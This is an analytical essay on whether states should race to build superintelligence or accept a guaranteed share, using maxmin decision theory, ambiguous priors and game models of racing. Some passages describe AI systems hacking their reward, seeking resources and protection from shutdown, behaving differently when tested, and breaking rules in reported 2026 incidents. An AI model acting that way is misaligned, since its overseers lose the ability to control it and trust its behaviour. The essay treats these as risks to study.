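The tolerances are tiny partly because of the high value placed on life, as well as because of curvature. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is roughly 47,000 times the level at which utility is zero. At a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's work. Growiec and Prettner warn that a person's willingness to shift spending between years may reveal little about humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They add that the political leaders and chief executives who will probably make the decision seem unusually tolerant of that risk. If so, the p* that governs the actual choice could be well below any that a benevolent planner would use.

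### When ruin is infinitely bad

Logarithmic utility has no upper or lower limit. The mathematician Karl Menger thought the missing upper limit was a fatal flaw, because a gamble whose payouts grew fast enough would be worth any price. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) replies that wealth is itself limited, so its utility stays finite even if the function has no upper limit. That seems right for a race whose prize is a thousand or even a million times present resources.

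The missing lower limit causes more trouble. As resources approach zero, their logarithm falls without limit. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* calls the result a "no-bankruptcy condition", since somebody with this utility function will refuse any gamble that might leave her with nothing. In the race, lowering the resources left after ruin from 0.01 to a millionth raises p* for a tenth of the total from 0.8 to 0.89. At a trillionth, p* is 0.93. As ruin approaches zero, p* approaches 1, whether the share is a hundredth of the total or a half. At the limit, a government would accept any share above zero under every prior that left some chance of defeat, so neither the size of the share nor ambiguity would affect its choice.

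Some people seem to reason this way about their own lives. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) describes experiments from 1998 and 2009 in which people considered taking a pill, for a reward, from a stack that contained one deadly pill. Some refused however small the chance of drawing the deadly pill. If death has a finite utility, expected-utility theory predicts that everyone will accept once the stack is big enough. Those who refused may have put no finite value on their lives, though they presumably accept small risks of death elsewhere, such as when crossing roads. They may also have found it hard to believe in odds of one in a billion.

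If ruin counted as an infinite loss, and accepting the share carried even a minute risk of ruin under some prior, both the share and the race would have a worst value of minus infinity, and the maxmin rule could not rank them. A large but finite loss avoids this problem.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) take the finite approach, modelling two states that can either race to build superintelligent AI or pause. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss, in which the rival wins but its AI stays under control, is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the benefit spills over. Loss of control is worth −C, where C may be greater than 1. They allow this because capping C would make the collapse of civilisation no worse in the model than subordination to a rival.

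In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. A state whose rival is pausing should also pause if C is at least 1.6. If the rival is racing, the state should pause only if C is at least about 8.9. The same scale can be used to value a guaranteed share, although a pause is not the same thing. For a share worth half as much as a safe win, p* would be 0.5 if ruin always meant a safe loss worth 0. If ruin always meant loss of control, p* would be 0.81 with C at 1.6 and 0.95 with C at 8.9. How much worse extinction is than defeat can therefore matter as much as the size of the share.

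### Rank, power and ideology

All these figures assume that the chooser wants resources for what they can provide. *Coercive Cooperation* concedes in a footnote that the small gap between 95 and 100 is based on material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred territory.

A liking for power over others raises the value of dominance but not the value of the share. If being on top is worth one point on the base-10 scale, the same as a tenfold increase in wealth, p* for a tenth of the total falls from 0.8 to 0.67. If it is worth five points, as much as the whole distance from ruin to dominance, p* falls to 0.4. A ruler who cares *only* about rank, and values holdings in proportion to their fraction of the total, has a p* of 0.5 for half and 0.1 for a tenth if ruin leaves him with nothing. Growth does not help him, because a thousandfold expansion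 leaves the fractions unchanged.

Drexler replies that abundance can soften competition over positional goods, which people value for the standing they confer. With abundance, everyone can have a high standard of living even if holdings are very unequal. This works if only one side cares about rank, since the other can concede first place and still be rich, but not if both insist on coming first. Drexler does not apply the argument to the desire for power over others.

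Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about how people might use the resources of a very wealthy future, raises the separate problem that some personal wants do not satiate, although most do. Someone might want twice as many years of bliss, more galaxies to own, or larger monuments than a rival has. As people grow richer, they shift their spending towards whatever satiates most slowly, so abundance could reveal tastes that scarcity had hidden.

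Even a weak preference of this kind can change the calculation. If we add a linear term worth 0.005 points per unit of resources to logarithmic utility, doubling the world's resources today would add 0.3 points through the logarithm and only 0.005 through the linear term, too little to notice. At a thousand times present resources, the linear term is worth five points, more than the logarithm's three. The break-even probability falls to 0.72 when the guaranteed share is half the total and 0.45 when it is a tenth. Drexler's argument depends on wants levelling off across the whole range from present wealth to a thousandfold increase, and we cannot establish that by observing people at present levels of wealth.

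Ideological goals can also be hard to satiate. *counter considerations on ai arms races* describes a "race thesis", that seeking a decisive advantage through AI is America's best bet for making its values dominate. Whether a share could satisfy such a goal depends on what the rivals want. Forethought imagines one group turning the Milky Way into its utopia while another, with different values, takes every other galaxy within reach. Each gets nearly everything it cares about. Compromise is much harder if both sides want as much as possible of the same resources for incompatible purposes, as when two peoples agree that worship matters most but worship different gods.

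Ideology makes defeat worse as well as victory better. Suppose the triumph of the chooser's ideology adds five points to the value of dominance, and the triumph of the rival's takes five points off the value of ruin. For a guaranteed share of a tenth of the total, p* is then (4 + 5) / (5 + 10), or 0.6, compared with 0.4 if only victory carries the extra five points. The more ideology matters, the closer p* comes to 0.5, whatever the size of the share. When rivals are well matched, estimates of the chance of winning are also likely to be near 0.5, so a government's attitude to ambiguity could easily decide whether it races.

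## How racing can end in conquest or loss of control

The utilities of conquest and loss of control measure how bad those outcomes would be. Their likelihood depends especially on what a rival does when it expects to lose and how much safety the racers give up for speed.

### A rival that expects to lose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence should expect the race to be extremely dangerous. They don't defend the assumptions themselves. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

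A lead in AI would be decisive against a nuclear power only if superintelligence arrived as a sudden leap, because rivals could match gradual gains. It would also have to destroy the rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A government that saw this coming would have a strong motive to attack before it lost its main protection. It might strike data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited. The leading country would be the likely target, so getting ahead could itself provoke a war.

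Katzke and Futerman consider how a leader might avoid an attack by its rivals. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they aren't racing to build it, and the leader doesn't need to race either. The leader might try to hide the project, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. The rivals might also hold off because they still expect to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. The leader loses its lead if rivals can steal its models, but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

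In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that anyone would attack. Policymakers who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were plainly improving itself faster and faster. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

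*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* collects separate papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), who disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody can tell what the other side has, so a quick and fairly open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it rewards companies and countries that cut corners. Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. If he is right, a government might start a war over an advantage its rival was never going to have.

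A preventive war could end in the conquest of either side, or in a nuclear exchange that destroys most of what either side could conquer. A nuclear exchange is not a separate category among the three endings, but its utility would presumably be close to that of loss of control.

A technical lead is therefore worth less than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 70 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, an 80 per cent chance of avoiding attack if it leads, and an 85 per cent chance of keeping control of what it builds. Its chance of dominance is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 48 per cent, even though it is the clear favourite to build superintelligence first.

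Even dominance might not be a victory for the winning country's citizens. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in charge of a superintelligence, perhaps one company or a handful of officials, would have the same decisive advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. If the chooser is a democracy that wants to remain one, some of the cases that the calculation treats as dominance should count as ruin.

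### Trading safety for speed

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding them for behaviour that looks right. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, as Rendall and colleagues explain, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Developers also don't learn from this process why a system behaves as it does, so one that behaved well in training may behave differently in use. Whatever its goals, more resources and protection from being switched off would help it achieve them. A very capable system with the wrong goals could therefore do enormous harm without any hostility towards people, just as someone building a dam may flood an anthill.

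Racing leaves less time to find and fix such problems. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers a race that doubles the speed of development. Safety researchers then have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it, so they have done less work by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. Racers also have reason to move people and computing power from safety to capabilities. Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety, even though each would benefit from the other's precautions.

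Much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these tests lose most of their value if the developer cannot stop when the result is bad. A warning is of little use to a company or government that thinks it will lose the race if it stops.

People who favour racing can reply that safety research itself depends on progress. Researchers may learn little from weaker systems about how stronger ones will behave, and advanced AI could do some of the safety research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety work when that work mattered most. That would help only if the lead lasted and the leader chose to use it that way. A long lead also gives rivals the strongest reason to steal or attack. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the current American administration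 cares whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

If AI can give one country a decisive advantage, the risk of losing control of it is also greater. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. And for one country to get so far ahead, its AI would probably have to improve very rapidly, leaving little time to develop methods of control that still worked.

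Losing control would harm the winner and the loser alike, but a government may still decide to run the risk. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. If they hold back, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which they consider just as bad whether or not China keeps control. They build it because that seems the smaller risk. They might decide differently if they thought extinction was worse than conquest. If China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and outcomes other than extinction and conquest count as no loss, holding back is better once extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as conquest.

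### From a race among teams to four strategic worlds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the formal model of this trade-off between safety and speed. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level.

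Suppose there are two teams, every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and each team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent (80 per cent with five teams). If both teams know both capabilities exactly, the chance rises to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Ignorance makes these teams more careful, but they do not face ambiguity, because they know the odds of every level of capability.

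Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint from May 2026 that has not had peer review, replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. Besides C, the cost that both states bear if the winner loses control, their model uses three main quantities:

- *Win probability, P.* This is a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. It depends on the gap in their capabilities, but the gap matters less when nobody is sure what building superintelligence requires. More uncertainty of this kind moves P towards one half.
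- *Safety level, s.* This is the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI. It is 1 for a winner that paused and 0.85 for one that raced.
- *Winner's advantage, W.* A safe loss is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1.

When the states are evenly matched and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The states are in one of four "worlds", depending on how this temptation to race compares with the harm from losing control.

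| World | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both fear a catastrophe too much to race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each wants to pause if the other does, but fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader will probably win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |

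When the states are evenly matched, technological uncertainty is low and the winner takes everything, the model gives Preemption if C is below 1.6, Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. If uncertainty doubles, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing does less to improve the odds. If uncertainty stays low but the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

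Subversion arises only when one state is clearly ahead. If C is 2 and the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. The risk of catastrophe is then about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race. In exchange, the leader accepts a 32 per cent chance that its rival wins and keeps control of its AI.

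Pausing in this model therefore does not guarantee a share. Even if both states pause, one eventually wins, and when W is 1 the other gets nothing. A mutual pause is worth exactly P, so a government that cannot settle on its chance of winning also cannot settle on the value of pausing.

Katzke and Futerman describe the Trust situation with simpler payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a Bayesian government holds back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above one in nine. A maxmin government holds back only if it can rule out every chance below one in nine. Ambiguity about the rival's intentions therefore pushes a maxmin government towards racing, so the argument for the share needs a guarantee that holds whatever the rival does.

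### What the race is worth when both sides run

If both states race and the winner takes everything, the formula from Roussel and colleagues reduces to

expected utility of racing = P·s − (1 − s)·C.

The state gets a safe win, worth 1, with probability P·s. A safe loss is worth 0. With probability 1 − s, the winner loses control and the state's payoff is −C, whichever side won.

Roussel and colleagues fix s at 0.85 for a state that races. The table below varies s from 0.70 to 0.95 and P from 0.3 to 0.7, with C held at 0.5. These values are illustrative.

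| | s = 0.70 | s = 0.825 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| P = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.45 |
| P = 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The best case is worth more than ten times as much as the worst, a spread that the value at the midpoints, 0.325, doesn't show. The chosen value of C also favors the race, because it puts loss of control only half as far below conquest as a safe win is above it. If C is 5, the value at the midpoints drops to −0.46, the range runs from about −1.3 to 0.4, and safety matters much more than the chance of winning.

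The states in the model don't face this spread, because each calculates with a single value of P and a single value of s. Technological uncertainty changes P but still leaves one number, so it is risk rather than ambiguity. A government applying the maxmin rule would also have to decide which combinations in the table its evidence rules out.

### How far informed estimates disagree

The 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues assign to a racing winner is a judgment based on earlier surveys. In one, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned more than 2,700 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38 and 51 per cent gave a catastrophic outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. Median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent. Roussel and colleagues admit that these studies involve a lot of uncertainty. The surveys also covered AI in general, so they don't directly measure s, which concerns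 the winner of a race.

More recent figures appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of prediction. It asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert gave these answers:

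| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The gap between the rows is the closest the survey comes to estimating the danger of haste. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But progress can be rapid without a race, since one careful developer could also move fast. The question is also about deaths, so the answers would miss a loss of control that left most people alive but powerless. And a median doesn't show the spread of opinion, which is what a maxmin chooser most needs to know.

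Groups of forecasters also disagree. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a much smaller disaster by the end of 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent.

Some disagreement about "doom" is only about what the word means. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use it for literal human extinction and others for something broader, and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

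The survey's published highlights contain no forecast of which country would gain a decisive advantage. Informed people disagree even about whether a race has begun. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it had not, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were releasing many frontier models for anyone to download. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first, although American politicians and companies spoke as if it were.

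If China is not racing, an American government might think it is very likely to finish first. But racing could convince China that it must race too. An estimate of P based on today's lead would leave out this reaction, so the government has to consider how China would respond to each of its options.

### AI agents that broke their limits in 2026

Rendall and colleagues say there is already evidence that AI systems pursuing reward knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. They cite three reports from 2026. In August, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, each published an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The third report is a security incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute.

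Such behaviour is strong evidence that AI systems sometimes break rules deliberately, so a developer cannot assume that a system that understands a limit will respect it.

A forecaster who sees AI systems break rules to earn rewards could reasonably raise her estimate of the early steps towards a loss of control while remaining unsure about the last steps to catastrophe. A system that breaks a rule for a reward need not be seeking lasting power, and breaking a rule is far easier than resisting a government determined to shut the system down. Such behaviour also doesn't show how much racing contributed, because there is no similar laboratory working at a slower pace for comparison. The forecaster should also be wary of reassuring test results, since frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and, according to Rendall and colleagues, sometimes behave differently when they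 do.

### Would the winner really dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that finishing first would bring complete domination. Very advanced AI might defeat a rival that was many generations behind but not one that was only a step behind. A large lead could be hard to build if each improvement takes more resources than the last and followers can learn from the leader's models. The leader could also lose its lead if a rival stole its models. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, but keeping out the best-resourced state hackers requires level 5. A rival that could not steal the models might still sabotage the leader's data centres.

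The strongest reply is that self-improving AI could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen but argue that such rapid improvement would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI does not dominate anyone.

The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that nuclear deterrence would survive even very advanced AI. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to rely on a plan it could never test under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off networks. If Fearon is right, conquest is a remote danger for the United States or China. His argument applies much less to countries without nuclear weapons, and it does not apply to companies.

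A state has less reason to race if it doubts that winning would let it dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this doubt by lowering the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff when neither side races. A state that expects its rival to hold back then gains nothing by racing. They leave the payoff for holding back while the rival races at 0, although they concede in a footnote that losing would be much less frightening if the winner could not dominate. Mutual racing is worth 1 to each side, so if being left behind were worth more than 1, holding back would be at least as good as racing whatever the rival did.

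Less obviously, the same doubts can make a race slightly more attractive to a maxmin government choosing between racing and a secure share. In the earlier numerical example, dominance was worth 1, conquest 0.2, loss of control 0 and the share 0.5. Suppose dominance is really worth 0.8 and conquest 0.4. Under the most favourable prior, the value of the race falls from 0.832 to 0.713. Under the worst prior, it rises from 0.308 to 0.364, because the government will probably lose and conquest is now less bad. A maxmin government judges the race by the worst prior, so it still prefers the share.

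Loss of control might also be less terrible than the example assumes. If no country could use AI to overwhelm a superpower, an escaped AI system might not be able to either. But a superpower facing a country with slightly better AI could defend itself with its own AI, which would be almost as good and would work for it. If AI is misaligned, the systems a country relies on for defence might be the ones that have escaped its control.

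## Which sets of priors make the share win

Informed people disagree about how a race would end, and a government that collects their estimates still has to decide which ones to admit to its set of priors. The maxmin rule chooses the share if even one admitted prior values the race below it, so the argument for the share may depend on that decision. Knowing that the odds are unknown doesn't tell the government which priors to admit. A minister who says she doesn't know her country's chance of winning may mean that it could be anything from 85 to 95 per cent, or anything from 5 to 95.

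### Evidence and attitude

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem, the prior set describes a person's preferences and need not match her evidence, so two people who have read the same intelligence reports can have different prior sets.

A person's choices also do not reveal what she believes. Suppose a player values a bet on red from Ellsberg's undisclosed urn at 0.4. She may be confident that the urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls. Or she may accept that it could hold any number from 0 to 100, but give the even mix a weight of 0.8 and the worst mix a weight of 0.2, which also gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. She would make the same bets on that urn in both cases.

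*Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) separates evidence from attitude by making the evidence part of the model. It represents the chooser's evidence as a set of priors, P, which she knows contains the true probabilities. It also assumes that she can compare a bet made with one body of information to the same bet made with another. Under axioms close to those of 1989, she rates each act by its lowest expected utility over a second set, φ(P), called the selected set, where φ represents her attitude toward the imprecision of her evidence.

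Two of their axioms, together with more standard ones, imply that the selected set φ(P) lies inside P, the set of priors the evidence allows. Under *Reduction under Precise Information*, a chooser whose evidence leaves only one prior evaluates each act using that prior. Under *Dominance*, if one act is at least as good as another under each prior in P taken alone, it is still at least as good when she knows only that the truth lies somewhere in P. A government whose evidence puts its chance of winning between 60 and 80 per cent therefore cannot behave as if the chance might be 30 per cent, but it may behave as if the chance were between 65 and 75 per cent.

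With three further axioms, the selected set takes a definite form:

φ(P) = (1 − ε){s(P)} + εP.

Here s(P) is the Steiner point, a kind of centre of P. For an interval, it is the midpoint. ε, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the chooser dislikes imprecise information. At ε = 0 she is a Bayesian who uses the central prior, and at ε = 1 she considers every prior in P. In between, she moves each prior towards the centre, to a fraction ε of its original distance from it.

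Suppose the evidence supports a range of 0.7 to 1 for a government's chance of winning, and its break-even probability is 0.8. The midpoint is 0.85, so the lowest chance in the selected set is 0.85 − 0.15ε. The government takes the share if ε is above one third and races if it is below. At one third, it regards the race as equivalent to a gamble with a known 0.8 chance of success, so it would accept a chance 0.05 below the midpoint in order to know the odds.

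The same calculation applies to the running example, where the evidence puts the risk of losing control, q, between 1 and 30 per cent, and the chance of winning if control holds, w, between 30 and 80 per cent. The Steiner point is a weighted average of the four extreme combinations. At that point the race is worth 0.558, slightly more than the 0.541 at the midpoints of the two ranges. The race's rating is then (1 − ε) × 0.558 + ε × 0.308, which falls below the share's 0.5 once ε exceeds about 0.23. A player with an ε of 0.2, like the one who gave the worst urn a weight of 0.2, would rate the race at 0.508 and narrowly prefer it to the share.

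A government can therefore accept that several priors fit the evidence, apply the maxmin rule to its selected set, and still race. The premise that nobody can determine the odds concerns P, the set of priors that fit the evidence, but the rule uses φ(P), the selected set. The earlier calculation set ε to 1, which in effect assumes that the government gives the centre of its evidence no special weight. Gilboa and colleagues derive the use of the whole set P from Caution, an assumption that favours a constant act unless the alternative is provably at least as good. They mention the smaller sets of Gajdos and colleagues as an option for people who find this too extreme.

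### How much ambiguity the share needs

Economists who apply the maxmin rule usually choose the prior set themselves. In *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity*, a review of this work in macroeconomics and finance, Ilut and Schneider (2022) say it often makes sense to keep the set fairly small, so that the model matches what people will pay to insure against ambiguity. They also warn that the set always reflects the chooser's attitude to ambiguity as well as her beliefs.

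Suppose a race ends in either dominance or ruin. The government's best estimate of its chance of winning is 0.9, and its break-even probability is 0.8, the figure for a share of a tenth of the expanded total under logarithmic utility. A Bayesian government would race. We can compare ways of building the set of priors by how much doubt each requires before a maxmin government takes the share instead.

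For the share to win, an interval of probabilities must extend below 0.8. Economists often centre such intervals on the best estimate, which works for quantities such as productivity growth. But an interval centred on 0.9 cannot extend above 1, so it cannot extend below 0.8 either, and a government with that best estimate would never strictly prefer the share, however little it knew. Dividing and multiplying the odds by the same factor to get the ends of the interval avoids this problem. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 2.25 gives 4 to 1, or 0.8, and multiplying by 2.25 gives about 20 to 1, or 0.95. The share wins if the government thinks its odds could be wrong by a factor of more than 2.25 in either direction.

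Another construction, epsilon-contamination, uses every prior of the form (1 − ε) × best estimate + ε × any prior. The worst case mixes in a prior under which ruin is certain, so the lowest chance of winning is 0.9 × (1 − ε). This falls below 0.8 when ε exceeds 0.11. A government that allowed a one-in-eight chance that its analysts' model was worthless would therefore take the share. Gajdos and colleagues use the same formula, here with the best estimate as the centre and every possible prior in P. A government that uses it assumes that its evidence does not strictly exclude anything.

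The set can also be a relative-entropy ball, which contains every prior within a certain statistical distance of the best estimate. In a race with two endings, the relative entropy of p from 0.9 is

p × ln(p / 0.9) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.1).

For p = 0.8 the relative entropy is 0.044, so the share wins if the radius of the ball is larger than that. Relative entropy measures how easily two probabilities can be told apart from data. If the true chance were 80 per cent, it would take roughly 67 independent races before the results favoured 80 per cent over 90 by 20 to 1. Since there may be only one race, no record of past races could justify a radius smaller than 0.044.

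The table keeps the best estimate at 0.9 and varies the offer.

| Offer and utility | Break-even probability | Contamination weight must exceed | Entropy radius must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth, logarithmic | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.044 |
| A hundredth, logarithmic | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Half, linear | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| A tenth, linear | 0.1 | 0.89 | 1.76 |

For the share to win in the last row, the government must give its own best estimate a weight of less than 11 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a best estimate. The entropy radius is so large that observing about two races would be enough to tell the probabilities apart. Ambiguity can therefore make the share the better choice for someone who soon gets little value from extra wealth, but it does very little to make a modest share attractive to someone who wants resources without limit.

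In the running example, very little ambiguity is needed for the share to win. At the midpoints, the race is worth 0.541, only slightly more than the share. Contaminating that estimate with a weight of 8 per cent is enough to reverse the choice, as is an entropy radius of 0.005. Ilut and Schneider note more generally that even a very small set of priors can lead to choices that differ from a Bayesian's.

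### Why the vacuous set proves too much

Under the vacuous prior set, which contains every possible prior, the race's rating is the utility of its worst ending. That utility is 0 in the running example, so any share worth more than 0 beats the race. A government that used this set would accept a share worth 0.1 rather than race, even though that share is worse than being conquered, which is worth 0.2.

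The result also does not depend on the size of the prize, the strength of the rivals or the state of safety research, and no discovery about AI would change it. If the government updates each prior by Bayes' rule as test results arrive, a prior that assigns probability 1 to a race ending in loss of control will still do so after any result to which it gave a positive probability, so the race's rating never changes. Similar reasoning would rule out ever crossing a road if staying at home is perfectly safe.

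The case for the share is also fragile under this set. If accepting the share leads to loss of control in even one state, however unlikely, both options have an expected value of 0 under their worst prior, and the rule ranks them equally.

Total ignorance about only one of the two quantities has less drastic effects. Suppose the government knows that the risk of losing control is at most 1 per cent but has no idea who would win. Under its worst prior, being conquered is almost certain and the race is worth 0.198. The government would then take a share only if it was better than being conquered. That requirement is much more reasonable, but a share that was barely better would still meet it.

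Ilut and Schneider describe an extreme case in which the chooser considers only priors that assign probability one to a single state, and they note that the theory does not require this. The argument for the share needs a set of priors small enough for evidence to change it, but large enough to include a prior under which the share is the better choice.

### Varying one source of doubt at a time

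In the running example, the race is worth (1 − q) × (0.2 + 0.8w). The worst prior combines the highest admitted risk of losing control, q, with the lowest admitted chance of winning, w. The government can therefore work out how high its lowest w must be for it to race.

| Highest admitted risk of losing control | Race only if the lowest chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 44% |
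| 20% | 53% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 40% | 79% |
| 50% | No chance is high enough |

If the government cannot rule out a 30 per cent chance of winning, the share wins even if safety researchers eliminate the risk of losing control, because the race is then worth 0.44. If the government instead knows that its chance of winning is 55 per cent, the share wins once the highest admitted risk of losing control passes 21.9 per cent. At the original set's highest risk of 30 per cent, the government would race only if its lowest admitted chance of winning rose from 30 to more than 64 per cent.

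These thresholds matter because the evidence about the two quantities is uneven. Experts have answered surveys about AI catastrophes, and the median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 10 per cent chance of one by 2100 if progress is rapid. A government that took 10 per cent as its highest risk of losing control would race if it could rule out a chance of winning below 44 per cent. Nobody has published comparable forecasts of who would win, so the set of priors is least constrained on the chance of winning, which matters most in this example.

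The thresholds also assume a share worth 0.5. With the original ranges, the race is rated 0.308, so a government offered a share worth only 0.3 would race without narrowing its set of priors.

A subtler assumption is that any risk of losing control can be paired with any chance of winning. Suppose the government's main doubt is how far its own laboratories will cut corners under pressure. If they are careful, it has a 45 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent risk of losing control. If they are reckless, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent risk of losing control. The race is worth 0.554 in the first case and 0.588 in the second, and every weighted average of the two priors gives a value in between, so a maxmin government races. If it instead let the two probabilities vary independently, it would also consider a prior with a 45 per cent chance of winning and a 30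 per cent risk of losing control. The race is worth only 0.392 under that prior, so the government would take the share.

The doubts could also be linked in the opposite way. A country that falls behind may abandon precautions to catch up, so a low chance of winning would come with a high risk of losing control, and the set of priors would include this bad combination. To know which priors are possible, the government needs evidence about how the two probabilities vary together, which separate forecasts cannot provide.

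### The veto of one pessimist

One pessimistic forecast is enough to make the share win, so whoever persuades the government to admit one has in effect decided the matter. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010) illustrate the problem in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*. A decision maker asks ten experts for the probability of an event, and nine say 0.4 while one says 0.1. If she admits all their opinions and every weighted average of them (the convex hull), her set runs from 0.1 to 0.4. The set would be the same if nine experts had said 0.1 and one had said 0.4.

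Crès and colleagues suggest limiting the weights that the decision maker may place on each expert. If she may use only one set of weights, she averages the opinions like a Bayesian. If she may use any weights, her set of priors is again the convex hull. Limits between these extremes let her take account of how many experts hold each view and still doubt which of them is right.

Suppose nine of ten advisers put their country's chance of winning the race at 90 per cent and the tenth puts it lower. The break-even probability is again 0.8. The tenth adviser changes the choice from the race to the share only if the government is willing to consider giving her estimate enough weight to bring the combined probability below 0.8.

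| The tenth adviser's estimate | Weight needed to reverse the choice |
|---|---|
| 79% | More than 91% |
| 50% | More than 25% |
| 10% | More than 12.5% |
| 0% | More than 11% |

If the set of priors is the convex hull of the advisers' estimates, any one of the four estimates would be enough to rule out the race. If all ten advisers have equal weight, none of them would be. With a cap of 15 per cent on each adviser's weight, an extreme dissenter could still rule out the race but a moderate one could not, which gives dissenters a reason to exaggerate. They have no such reason under the convex hull, because an estimate of 79 per cent rules out the race just as an estimate of zero does.

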